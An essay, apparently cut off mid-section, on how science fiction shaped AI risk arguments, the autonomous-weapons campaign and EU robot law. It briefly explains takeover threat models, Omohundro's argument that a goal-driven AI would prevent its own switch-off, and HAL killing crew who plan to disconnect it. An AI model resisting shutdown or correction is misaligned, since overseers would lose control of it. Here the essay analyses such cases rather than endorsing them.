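Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

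In his next two sentences, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, Good found it curious that people made this point "so seldom outside of science fiction" and added that it was "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Later admirers tend to leave this out. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, ends the quotation after the claim about the last invention, omitting both the condition about docility and the praise of science fiction.

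Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on whether each improvement is easier or harder than the one before. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, even an endless series of redesigns would be finished within four years (2 + 1 + ½ + …). If each redesign instead takes 50% longer than the last, the first five alone take more than 26 years. Machines would improve in both cases, but only the first is an explosion. Novelists choose the speed of improvement in their stories, so fiction can't be used to determine which case is right.

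Good also thought such a machine would probably be built within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was wrong about the date, though he correctly expected artificial neural circuitry to be the way forward.

AI research influenced the most famous fictional AI, HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL kills most of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Kubrick consulted Good about computing. A researcher who cites HAL is therefore partly drawing on another researcher's ideas, much as officials who found *WarGames* realistic were agreeing with the screenwriters' adviser.

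In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) calls HAL "malign", which is how most viewers remember it. In the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, HAL breaks down because its duty to report accurately conflicts with orders to hide the purpose of the mission. Like Speedy, HAL is caught between two instructions, but with more lethal results.

### Vinge and his readers

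Vernor Vinge was a computer science professor and a novelist, so his fiction and nonfiction are hard to separate. He published the novella *True Names* in 1981. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dates his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" to a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine. He used the term to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee.

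Vinge (1993) gave the fullest statement of this idea in *Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He built on Good's work but thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequences. In the version titled *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that the kind of machine Good described would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

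Vinge also suggested that science-fiction writers were the first to run into the problem, as his own career shows. As a young writer he wanted to write stories with interstellar empires, supercomputers and artificial intelligence. But if artificial intelligence arrives before the empires, it is not obvious why humans would still be in charge when the empires are founded. Vinge could not make his plot consistent, and he turned the reason into his forecast. Of all these cases, this is the best example of fiction generating a threat model. But the model came from his effort to extrapolate consistently, which a careful historian of technology could have done without writing a story.

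*Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a mailing-list message Yudkowsky wrote at 18, is an early record of his debt to Vinge. In it, he quotes Vinge on youthful hopes and compares Vinge's upbringing in the 1950s with his own. The message is good evidence because he wrote it at the time and had no reputation to protect. However, the quotation comes from the foreword to a collection of Vinge's fiction, where Vinge explains his thinking, and not from a story. Vinge gave Yudkowsky his subject, but Yudkowsky was eager in those years to bring the Singularity about and made its dangers the centre of his work only later.

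Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* claims that Vinge's two essays contain basically every concept people now argue about. That is generous, since the essays say little about how training could give a machine the wrong goal. The article also acknowledges that the mathematician John von Neumann imagined runaway machine intelligence before Vinge did.

Vinge's influence on the philosopher Nick Bostrom is harder to trace. The central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), according to a review by Brundage (2015), is that the default outcome of building a superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic. Bostrom knew Vinge's work but preferred Good's term, "intelligence explosion", because "singularity" had acquired utopian overtones. He opened the book with a story, but he wrote it himself, clearly to fit an argument he already had. In the fable, which he leaves unfinished, a flock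 of sparrows decides to raise an owl to help with the nests, and most of them want to find an egg before anyone works out how to tame an owl.

### From the hostile machine to the indifferent one

In spring 2014 the film *Transcendence* starred Johnny Depp as a dying AI researcher whose colleagues upload his mind to a computer. Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used its release as the occasion for an article in the *Independent* and elsewhere. They warned that the film might tempt people to dismiss superintelligent machines as science fiction, which could be a historic mistake. In support, they cited recent progress in AI, Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and the lack of any physical law that would stop machines from surpassing brains.

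That argument doesn't depend on an uploaded mind, so the film supplied the article's timing and first paragraph but no part of its threat model. The film may also have brought the article extra readers. *Superintelligence* came out a few months later, and nobody can tell how much each contributed to the attention that followed.

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, lists Hawking and his co-authors among the scholars who used films to explain their views. Eden writes that nearly all careful accounts reject the robot uprising and locate the danger in a machine's indifference to people rather than in malevolence. But the references to films, he argues, led critics to keep attacking film plots, and some even attributed those plots to writers who had disowned them. Eden still praises *2001* and *Ex Machina* as subtler than *The Terminator*.

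The standard picture of an indifferent machine is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips. Bostrom published a version in 2003. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who credits the example to Yudkowsky, uses it to explain why an AI might resemble no human being, not even a psychopath. The machine would turn people into paperclips because they are made of matter, not out of hostility. The example amounts to "The Monkey's Paw" without the holy man, whose malice made Jacobs's story a poor fit.

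An indifferent machine may still behave like a hostile one. Eden cites an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that self-preservation could be a basic drive in such systems. A paperclip machine will make fewer paperclips if someone switches it off, so preventing the switch-off serves its goal unless its designers have given it a reason to allow the interruption. On this account, HAL could have locked the astronaut out without fear or resentment.

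The change matters more for the remedy. A film's hero can defeat a hostile machine once it attacks. If the fault lies in the machine's objective, engineers have to find it before they switch the machine on, or at least keep the ability to correct it afterwards. But the paperclip maximiser is also an invented case, so while it shows that catastrophe doesn't require malice, it can't show that catastrophe is likely. It pursues one fixed goal without limit, whereas a trained system may have no such goal, or several that conflict.

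Replacing the villain did not end the association with fiction. *Superintelligence FAQ* makes "Sounds a lot like science fiction" its first objection and replies with a list of serious people who are worried. The list may reassure readers embarrassed by the subject, but it doesn't address whether those people are right to worry. Wiener had faced the same suspicion half a century earlier. U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* introduced an interview with him by asking whether the idea was "just science fiction". He replied that the danger was real and described it as "essentially intellectual laziness".

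### What working researchers read

Famous authors may not be typical of AI researchers. For *What AI researchers read* (2022), Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. From the interviews and existing evidence, they identified six areas in which literature plays a role: research focus, career choice, community formation, communication with the public, ethical thinking and ideas about future societies.

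The influence researchers describe is mostly modest. In Dillon (2022), *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, a summary of the study, one researcher says that Asimov's robot stories made her want to work in cognitive robotics. Another, who works on network technology, remembers that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* got his team thinking about a cooler interface, though it didn't give them their research ideas. A specialist in computers that respond to emotion learned about human behaviour from Agatha Christie. One major research centre named communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a hint to read them. Dillon worries that such a shared canon, written largely by white Anglo-American men, may put some people off the field.

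Dillon found that claims of direct influence are "actually very rare" and often turn out to be wrong. For example, Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a technical magazine, although people say he invented it in a story. Clarke's fiction did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying, without success, to design a space elevator.

Many interviewees had to deal with films about AI when they talked to the public. They used *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein* as an example, or to start explaining why their own work was nothing like it. They were using these stories to illustrate a point more than drawing inspiration from them, and sometimes they were trying to limit the harm the stories had done to public perceptions of their work.

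The study was a pilot, and Dillon writes that the six categories need further testing. Interviews with twenty people can show that an influence exists, but not how common it is. If an influence affected one researcher in ten, even a random sample of that size would miss it about 12 percent of the time. The researchers were also describing their influences from memory, and someone who absorbed an idea from a film at nine may not know it. The interviews covered reading and work in general rather than judgements of risk, and Dillon gives no example of a researcher who learned to fear a particular danger from a novel. The journal's editor noted in a mailing-list exchange, *artificial intelligence and science fiction* (Baker, Royar and Schaffer, 2022), that the study set out to fill a gap, because hardly anyone had collected evidence on the question before.

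### Source or illustration?

Turing and Good each gave their warning at least once without referring to fiction. Wilks quotes another remark of Turing's from 1951, which does not mention Butler. Turing said that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people could keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, described machines that design better machines until an "explosion" occurs, and thought the result could be utopia or human extermination. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

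This favours the view that the stories were illustrations, more strongly for Turing than for Good. Good's 1965 remark implies that he had come across the idea in science fiction, and he could have done so before 1959. The omission of a novel from a technical report proves little about whether it influenced the writer, and the same is true of Clarke not mentioning *The Cobra Event* in a medical journal.

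*Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, remarks on the "strong overlap" between Wiener's 1960 article and the forum's own discussions of AI risk. Even if the forum's members reached the same conclusions without reading Wiener, the overlap is weaker evidence than it looks that the argument follows from thinking carefully about machines and goals. Wiener and the members had grown up on the same tales of genies and three wishes, and both could have taken the argument from those.

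There is better evidence from economics that the threat model of an incomplete objective would very probably exist without Jacobs's story. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. People now apply the principle, known as Goodhart's law, to cases such as hospitals that meet a waiting-time target by redefining waiting. It is the monkey's paw problem in another form, since a measure stops tracking what people want once someone pushes hard to improve it. Jacobs's story did give Wiener a way to make the idea memorable to his readers.

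## The Terminator and the campaign to ban autonomous weapons

Many AI researchers have to tell the public that their work is nothing like *The Terminator*. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, face the same comparison, partly because they call the weapons "killer robots". In the 1984 film, an American defence network called Skynet decides that people are the enemy, starts a nuclear war and builds humanoid machines to hunt down the survivors. The name Skynet resurfaced after a break-in by AI agents in July 2026.

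Opponents of a ban say the campaign depends on fear of that story. Political scientists have been able to test this more directly than any claim about Reagan or Clinton, because they could interview the campaigners and survey the public during the debate.

### The campaign and its critics

In November 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, which called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. *Losing Humanity* argued that such weapons could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. It also invoked the Martens Clause, a passage in the law of war that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific treaty applies. Public opinion of these weapons therefore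 has some legal weight, and so does the question of whether films shaped that opinion.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began work in April 2013. In May 2014 governments held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers.

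By then the complaint about fiction was already familiar. In *Forbes* in February 2013, the law professor Gregory McNeal accused Human Rights Watch of using scare tactics to simplify legally, morally and technically complex issues. The complaint is both that campaigners used *The Terminator* on purpose and that the public's fear comes from it.

Some people who want limits on these weapons dislike the Terminator comparison too. According to *The ‘Black Mirror’ spectre and autonomous weapons*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, the film is useless to anyone trying to preserve human control because it doesn't support a realistic discussion of the technology. Worse, people often bring up the Terminator to dismiss serious questions about how much control humans will keep. If so, the film may have hurt the campaign more than it helped.

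### What campaigners did with science fiction

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, interviewed the campaign's leaders in depth and attended key events as a participant observer. Scholars of world politics had written a great deal about what films mean but had rarely observed how people use them. Carpenter was interested in "constitutive" effects, in which a story supplies the concepts people use in an argument. For example, calling a weapon a robot encourages people to think of it as a soldier who makes choices, while calling it a weapon system directs attention to the people who built and launched it.

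In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a 2013 blog post written while her research was still under way, Carpenter reported that the media and independent bloggers were responsible for most of the "sci-fi framing", rather than the campaign's own organisations. Headlines from the time support this. *The Economist* published "Terminator or Robocop?" in May 2013. When the first Geneva meeting opened a year later, a *Wall Street Journal* blog ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots", borrowing the subtitle of the second *Terminator* film.

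But the campaigners were partly responsible for the science fiction pictures that journalists printed. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, wrote a post called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" in February 2014, as a remake of *RoboCop* reached cinemas. In the week before the Geneva meeting, she published another called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Carpenter's conversations with campaigners also suggested that they had always meant the label "killer robots" mainly to interest the media.

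Carpenter noticed another use of fiction that has little to do with fear. Jokes about science fiction calmed arguments that might otherwise have become ugly, and gave people who disagreed about very serious matters a sense of belonging to the same slightly nerdy group. Sharing jokes about Skynet may make it easier for diplomats and campaigners to keep talking.

This research makes it unlikely that the campaign got its idea of the threat from the film. *Losing Humanity* warns of a machine that can't distinguish civilians from combatants and a government that uses it and escapes the blame, not of a machine that rebels. Campaign leaders had a reason to play down Hollywood's influence when an academic asked about it, so Carpenter's observation of events matters as well as the interviews.

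### Whether the label frightened the public

A survey of 1,000 Americans provides evidence on the claim about public fear. YouGov conducted it for Carpenter on 10–12 May 2013, a few weeks after the campaign's launch, with a sample that matched the population on characteristics including age, race, income, party and military status. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that 39 percent strongly opposed the trend towards completely autonomous weapons and 16 percent somewhat opposed it, while 26 percent were in favour and 18 percent were not sure. When asked about the campaign for a ban, 53 percent supported it and 19 percent opposed it.

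In an experiment within the survey, half the respondents read about "robotic weapons" in the first question and half about "lethal robots". The second question referred either to a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons or to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The frightening versions made almost no difference to the answers, and any difference was within the margin of error.

Respondents also explained their answers in their own words. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), Carpenter's first account of the results, quotes one who was unsure: "Sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." Others worried about corrupt people getting hold of the weapons, or thought drones were dangerous enough with a human at the controls. Supporters most often said the weapons would protect American troops.

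Opposition was highest among active-duty troops, according to the same account, and the highly educated and well informed were also more opposed than average. This is evidence against the idea that the fear comes from knowing about weapons only through films. The finding about active-duty troops is weak, though, because the United States had about 1.4 million of them among roughly 240 million adults, so a matched sample of 1,000 would include about six. Veterans and people with relatives in the military were also more opposed than the general public, and the sample would have included many more of them.

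Carpenter and her departmental colleague Kevin Young analysed the question more fully in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018). In their summary for Good Authority, they describe asking a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction, including several featuring killer robots. Half went through the list before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half did so afterwards.

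In the sample as a whole, neither the words "killer robots" nor the reminder about films had a significant effect on opposition to autonomous weapons. The result for "killer robots" held after statistical adjustment for other influences. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially when the list of films came first. This pattern appeared only among the most dedicated viewers.

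An effect on fans could easily disappear in the average. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 respondents were dedicated viewers, with 50 in each half, and that the reminder turned 10 more of the 50 who received it against the weapons. Opposition would rise by 20 points among those fans but by only 2 points across their half of the sample. Two random halves of this size can differ by 6 points through chance alone, so the researchers would correctly report no significant effect on the public. Even if they compared only the fans, a 20-point gap between two groups of 50 would be barely distinguishable from chance.

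The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation, like the one for gene editing. Enthusiasm for technology can hardly explain this one, though, since it ought to make fans keener on the weapons. Fans' extra opposition after a reminder of the films is better evidence of cause, because the order of the questions was random. That increase probably does come from thinking about the films.

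Young and Carpenter concluded that legitimate fears about the weapons explain the opposition better than the campaign's language does. They noted that few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views. Most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons.

By 2013, nearly everyone in both halves of the sample already knew about the Terminator. Reminding people of the film can therefore only test the effect of making it more salient, and provides little evidence of how it had affected them over the previous 29 years. A commentary from an Estonian defence think tank (ICDS, 2018) quotes the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, who is "continually struck" by how much the films influence the debate. Scharre wonders whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the films. Researchers cannot test this with a survey experiment, because no comparable public grew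 up without them.

Hollywood has produced many kinds of armed robot, some of them loyal or likeable, so the supply of stories can't by itself explain why the robot uprising became the standard reference. Carpenter suspected that people chose that story partly because they were already uneasy about machines that decide to kill.

### Opposition depends on the circumstances

Other researchers found that public opposition was easier to shift with an argument about military need. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated a version of Carpenter's question in 2016. Without any added context, 48 percent of his respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 38 percent supported them. Support was higher among respondents who were given scenarios in which the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives.

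Horowitz (2016) argued in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that public opposition to autonomous weapons is "contextual". Most people know little about the subject, so their first answer may not be a settled view. He therefore thought it was too early for campaigners to say that the weapons violate the public conscience.

Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only scenarios that favoured the weapons, and none in which a machine malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. She also thought he was measuring when people will set a moral concern aside rather than whether they have one. Many people say they would accept torture if a bomb were about to go off, but that doesn't mean they have no objection to it. Horowitz replied that he had left out unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter's survey had already established that people start out opposed.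 He strongly suspected that such scenarios would have increased the opposition.

Carpenter and Horowitz agree on the numbers but disagree about what the legal phrase "the public conscience" means. Carpenter's survey supports the campaign if the phrase means what people say unprompted, but Horowitz's results are a warning if it means a view that survives a good argument for the other side, since a government that wants these weapons will make that argument.

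*Adopting AI* (2023) later found a similar pattern in American surveys from 2018 and 2020, in which average support for autonomous weapons rose from 2.03 to 2.31 when respondents imagined a severe emergency. It names *The Terminator* as a possible reason for the low initial support but doesn't test the idea. The multi-country study *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that most such experiments have used American respondents and often "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval.

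Reminding the general public of *The Terminator* didn't change their views on autonomous weapons, while a sentence about protecting soldiers did. The studies used different samples and questions, so their effect sizes aren't comparable, but they give little reason to think that better publicity about fiction would settle the debate either way.

### General Selva's "terminator conundrum"

General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also invoked the film when he took questions at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 21 January 2016. In the transcript, Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), he says that building autonomous vehicles has become relatively simple. He saw the hard part as the "terminator conundrum", which arises when a machine with an intelligence of its own can inflict mortal harm. He asked how anyone would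 document that intelligence or know with certainty what it was going to do.

The moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, objected that a sea mine already detonates by itself when it detects a certain sound. Selva replied that such weapons were "robotic, but not intelligent", because engineers program the sound signature into the mine and test it until they know precisely what it will do. He could imagine telling a newer weapon to learn a signature for itself and then identify a target, but a human had to decide whether to attack.

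Selva's problem is one of testing. A weapon trained to recognise tanks may have learned to look for muddy fields instead, just as the video-game system learned to run to the right rather than find the coin. The problem's memorable name comes from the film, but the Terminator is a poor example of it because it understands its orders.

He returned to the film that August at another think tank. In *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016), he argued for international limits but admitted that some countries would break them. Without an agreed limit, he said, there would be no baseline for judging whether someone was on the way to creating "something like a Terminator". Garamone (2016), covering the event for the Defense Department's own news service, opened by suggesting that the idea behind the films might not be so far-fetched.

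In November 2012, more than three years before Selva used the phrase, the Pentagon issued a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive allowed autonomous weapons that passed a senior review, so Selva's personal limit was stricter than the written rule. The Terminator did not create the policy, but it gave Selva a quick way to explain his own limit to an audience.

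The same image can also support an argument for building the weapons. Scharre's 2017 slides, titled "The Terminator Dilemma", quote Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, on what might happen "If our competitors go to Terminators". Work was asking how the United States should respond if rivals' machines turned out to make faster decisions, even bad ones.

### Slaughterbots

In November 2017 some supporters of a ban tried to replace the Terminator with a different image of autonomous weapons. *Slaughterbots* is a film of about eight minutes that Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, made with the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded. In the opening scene, an executive on stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. The executive tells a delighted audience that $25 million buys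 enough drones to kill half a city. News reports then show swarms killing politicians from one party, and later students who had shared a political video. Nobody knows who sent the drones. At the end Russell appears as himself and says that the technologies already exist.

The drones in *Slaughterbots* have no goals of their own, and they kill only their intended targets. The danger comes from the people who buy them, because a small group could carry out a massacre that once would have needed an army. This scenario is also a better argument for a treaty than Skynet is, because governments can forbid companies to manufacture a particular weapon more easily than they can ban a computer from becoming self-aware.

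Scharre, who also worries about autonomous weapons, called the scenario in *Slaughterbots* science fiction. He argued that people would develop defences against small drones, that governments had no obvious reason to mass-produce weapons for terrorists, and that a treaty would not stop terrorists from adapting commercial drones. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues replied that mass production was the real danger and that a treaty could prevent it. Their dispute is about manufacturing and defence, which engineers can study without the film, so *Slaughterbots* at least directed the argument towards questions that can be answered.

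Campaigners showed the film *Slaughterbots* in Geneva during the first meeting of the CCW's formal group of governmental experts, and it quickly drew millions of views online. Its effect on the diplomats is unknown. Governments had decided to create the group in December 2016, eleven months before the film came out, so it can't have caused the formal talks. The United States and Russia continued to resist a binding treaty afterwards. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024) says that researchers know relatively little about whether such narratives influence the public in any country. There seems to be no study of their influence on diplomats. Diplomats follow instructions from their capitals, so a change in a delegation's instructions that mentioned swarms or face recognition would be useful evidence.

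### Software that proposes targets

The systems that caused most concern by 2025 and 2026 do not look like the machines in either film. Some are drones that can follow a target by themselves for the last part of a flight, which is useful when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Others are programs that sift phone records, video and other data and recommend people or buildings to attack.

The best-known account of such a program comes from the Israeli magazine *+972*, which in April 2024 interviewed six intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender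 as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

If the officers' figures are right, 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked, or 10 percent, were marked wrongly. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. A person would have approved every name, but could hardly have found many of the mistakes in that time.

| | *The Terminator* | *Slaughterbots* | Target-proposing software |
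|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | A defence network that turns on people | An unknown group that buys drones | An army that relies on a faulty list |
| How it happens | The machine chooses its own aim | The machine does what its owner wants | The software makes errors and a hurried person approves them |
| Who is harmed | Humanity | Whoever the attacker selects | People wrongly marked, and those near them |
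| What might prevent it | Never giving the network control | A ban on making the weapons | Better data, longer checks, fewer strikes |

This kind of software is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, because a human approves each attack. It also stays within the limit that Selva set in 2016, since the machine learns a signature and identifies a target, but a person decides whether to attack. A rule meant to prevent the Terminator can therefore permit a process in which almost no human judgement remains.

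There is little evidence that the film caused this gap, even though it teaches viewers to look for a missing human. In 2012 *Losing Humanity* already treated a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that it made no practical difference. The narrower focus may be due more to the armies that rely on targeting software and don't want a treaty to cover it.

The first *Terminator* film contains a small example of the newer problem, in which a machine kills the wrong people because its data is incomplete. Skynet's records give only its target's name and city, so its assassin looks up Sarah Connor in the telephone book and kills two other women listed under that name. People seldom have this scene in mind when they mention the film.

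The campaign's language has moved in this direction. In 2024, the campaign warned of systems that reduce targets "to data points" (Lushenko, 2025, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*). The press has been slower to change its pictures. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) asked what the next round of talks would do about "algorithmic warfare", but the website JusticeInfo illustrated the article with a stock image named "killer-robots-army".

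### Where the UN talks stand

That round was the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), most countries supported work towards a treaty.

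They did not get it. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and in the early hours of Saturday 21 November it was still refusing to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the 128 member countries will therefore keep talking for two more years.

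Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could be seen less favourably. Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to a fourteenth year of talks. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk because armies were already using the technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle".

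The consensus rule explains much of this. If each of 128 countries independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 28 percent of the time. Governments influence each other, though, and some were never close to 99 percent likely to accept. Russia and the United States both want fewer limits on developing these weapons. Even if *The Terminator* had turned the whole public against the weapons, one government could still have stopped the negotiations.

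Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia could not veto such a treaty, but it could refuse to sign.

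## Fiction in AI lawmaking in Brussels and Washington

The European Parliament passed a resolution on civilian robots nine months before campaigners showed *Slaughterbots* to diplomats in Geneva. Its first recital mentions Frankenstein's monster. President Joe Biden, who had earlier watched a film about a rogue AI, signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Critics of both measures complained that lawmakers were getting their ideas from fiction. The resolution's draft survives, and a reporter recorded what Biden's aide said about the film, so readers can check how much fiction influenced each measure.

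### What the resolution took from fiction

The European Parliament can't propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. It did this in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, passed on 16 February 2017, which mainly concerns who should pay when a robot causes damage. The text opens with recitals, which give the reasons for the requests that follow.

Recital A lists Frankenstein's monster, the statue that came to life for Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of the Czech playwright Karel Čapek. Parliament presents these as evidence that people have long "fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines", not as warnings, although Frankenstein's monster murders several people and Čapek's robots destroy humanity. The next recital is about a new industrial revolution.

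The stories are not about machines in the usual sense. Frankenstein used body parts, Pygmalion used ivory and the Golem's maker used clay, while Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh. A few pages later, Parliament lists "absence of life in the biological sense" among the features of a "smart robot", which would exclude Frankenstein's monster.

Parliament gives Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, their own recital and a footnote that sets them out in full. It says the laws must be "directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots", since they can't be turned into machine code. Parliament gives the laws a larger role than it gives Frankenstein, because it treats rules from a short story as if they applied to real engineers. But none of its requests to the Commission relies on them. A voluntary code of conduct in the annex includes the principle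 that "robots should not harm a human", but it cites the doctors' maxim "first, do no harm". The code's four main principles are the standard ones of medical ethics, and Asimov probably had no effect on its wording.

In an opinion printed with the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the Civil Liberties Committee called for principles that would forbid robots to kill or injure people and require them to obey human orders. These are roughly Asimov's first two laws, presented without his name. The committee also wanted the principles to be "based on empirical research", which Asimov's laws were not. Parliament left this wording out of the resolution and settled for a general demand that humans keep control of intelligent machines.

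### Electronic persons

The resolution's most notorious idea, a legal status for robots as "electronic persons", came from a problem in liability law. Under existing rules, a victim can usually claim compensation by showing that a product was defective or that somebody could have foreseen and avoided the harm. A robot that learns from experience might cause harm nobody could have foreseen, without having a defect a court would recognise.

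Suppose a delivery robot learns a shortcut and knocks down a pedestrian, whose injuries cost €50,000. If the robot's maker and owner were both careful, the pedestrian may get nothing. Parliament listed six options for the Commission to study, the first of which was compulsory insurance. If there are 10,000 such robots and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident like this in a year, insurers should expect ten claims a year, totaling €500,000. An annual premium of about €50 per robot would cover them without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

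Under the last of the six, electronic personhood, the most sophisticated robots might "in the long run" become persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause", so the delivery robot itself would owe the €50,000. But a robot has no money unless someone gives it some, so its maker or owner would still have to pay into a fund or buy insurance. The main practical difference might be that the maker or owner would owe nothing beyond that, just as shareholders don't owe a company's debts. In the same resolution, Parliament wrote that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

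None of this argument depends on a story. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who drafted the text, told Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that its cornerstone was RoboLaw, a Commission-funded research project she had learned about at a workshop in 2014. She wanted to deal with self-driving cars and drones first and thought electronic personality "could be an option later". Nextgov's *The EU Is Exploring Legal Personhood for Robots* (2017) also reports that she told The Verge the text wasn't meant as a science-fiction thought experiment. Delvaux had reason to play down fiction, since the press was already writing about robot rights, but the legal reasoning in the text supports her account. She had studied Latin, Greek and French literature before she entered politics, which may explain why the text mentions Pygmalion.

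### What members cut from the draft

The European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (31 May 2016) was much closer to science fiction than the text members passed.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Literary opening | Frankenstein, Pygmalion, the Golem, Čapek | The same |
| Asimov's laws | Directed at people until robots become self-aware, "if ever" | Directed at people, with no mention of self-awareness |
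| AI that surpasses human intellect | Possible within decades, with a threat to human control and perhaps "the survival of the species" | Possible in the long term, with no threat mentioned |
| Electronic persons | "Specific rights and obligations" | Responsibility for damage |
| Effect of a robot's greater autonomy | Other people's responsibility falls | Its trainer's responsibility rises |
| A robot's compensation fund | Could also receive payments for the robot's work | No mention of payments |

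In the last of these cuts, members deleted the end of a sentence, so the final text asks the Commission to ensure that a fund would "not only" guarantee compensation, with no second purpose given.

Members removed most of what sounded like a film but kept the paragraph that cites fiction, so counting literary references is a poor way to measure how far fiction shaped a law. Cutting the passage on the survival of the species may also have been a mistake. It was the draft's clearest statement that people might lose control of advanced AI, a danger that many AI researchers take seriously. The two texts don't show why members cut it. If they were embarrassed by how it sounded, the association with science fiction led them to drop a real threat model.

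### The experts' objections

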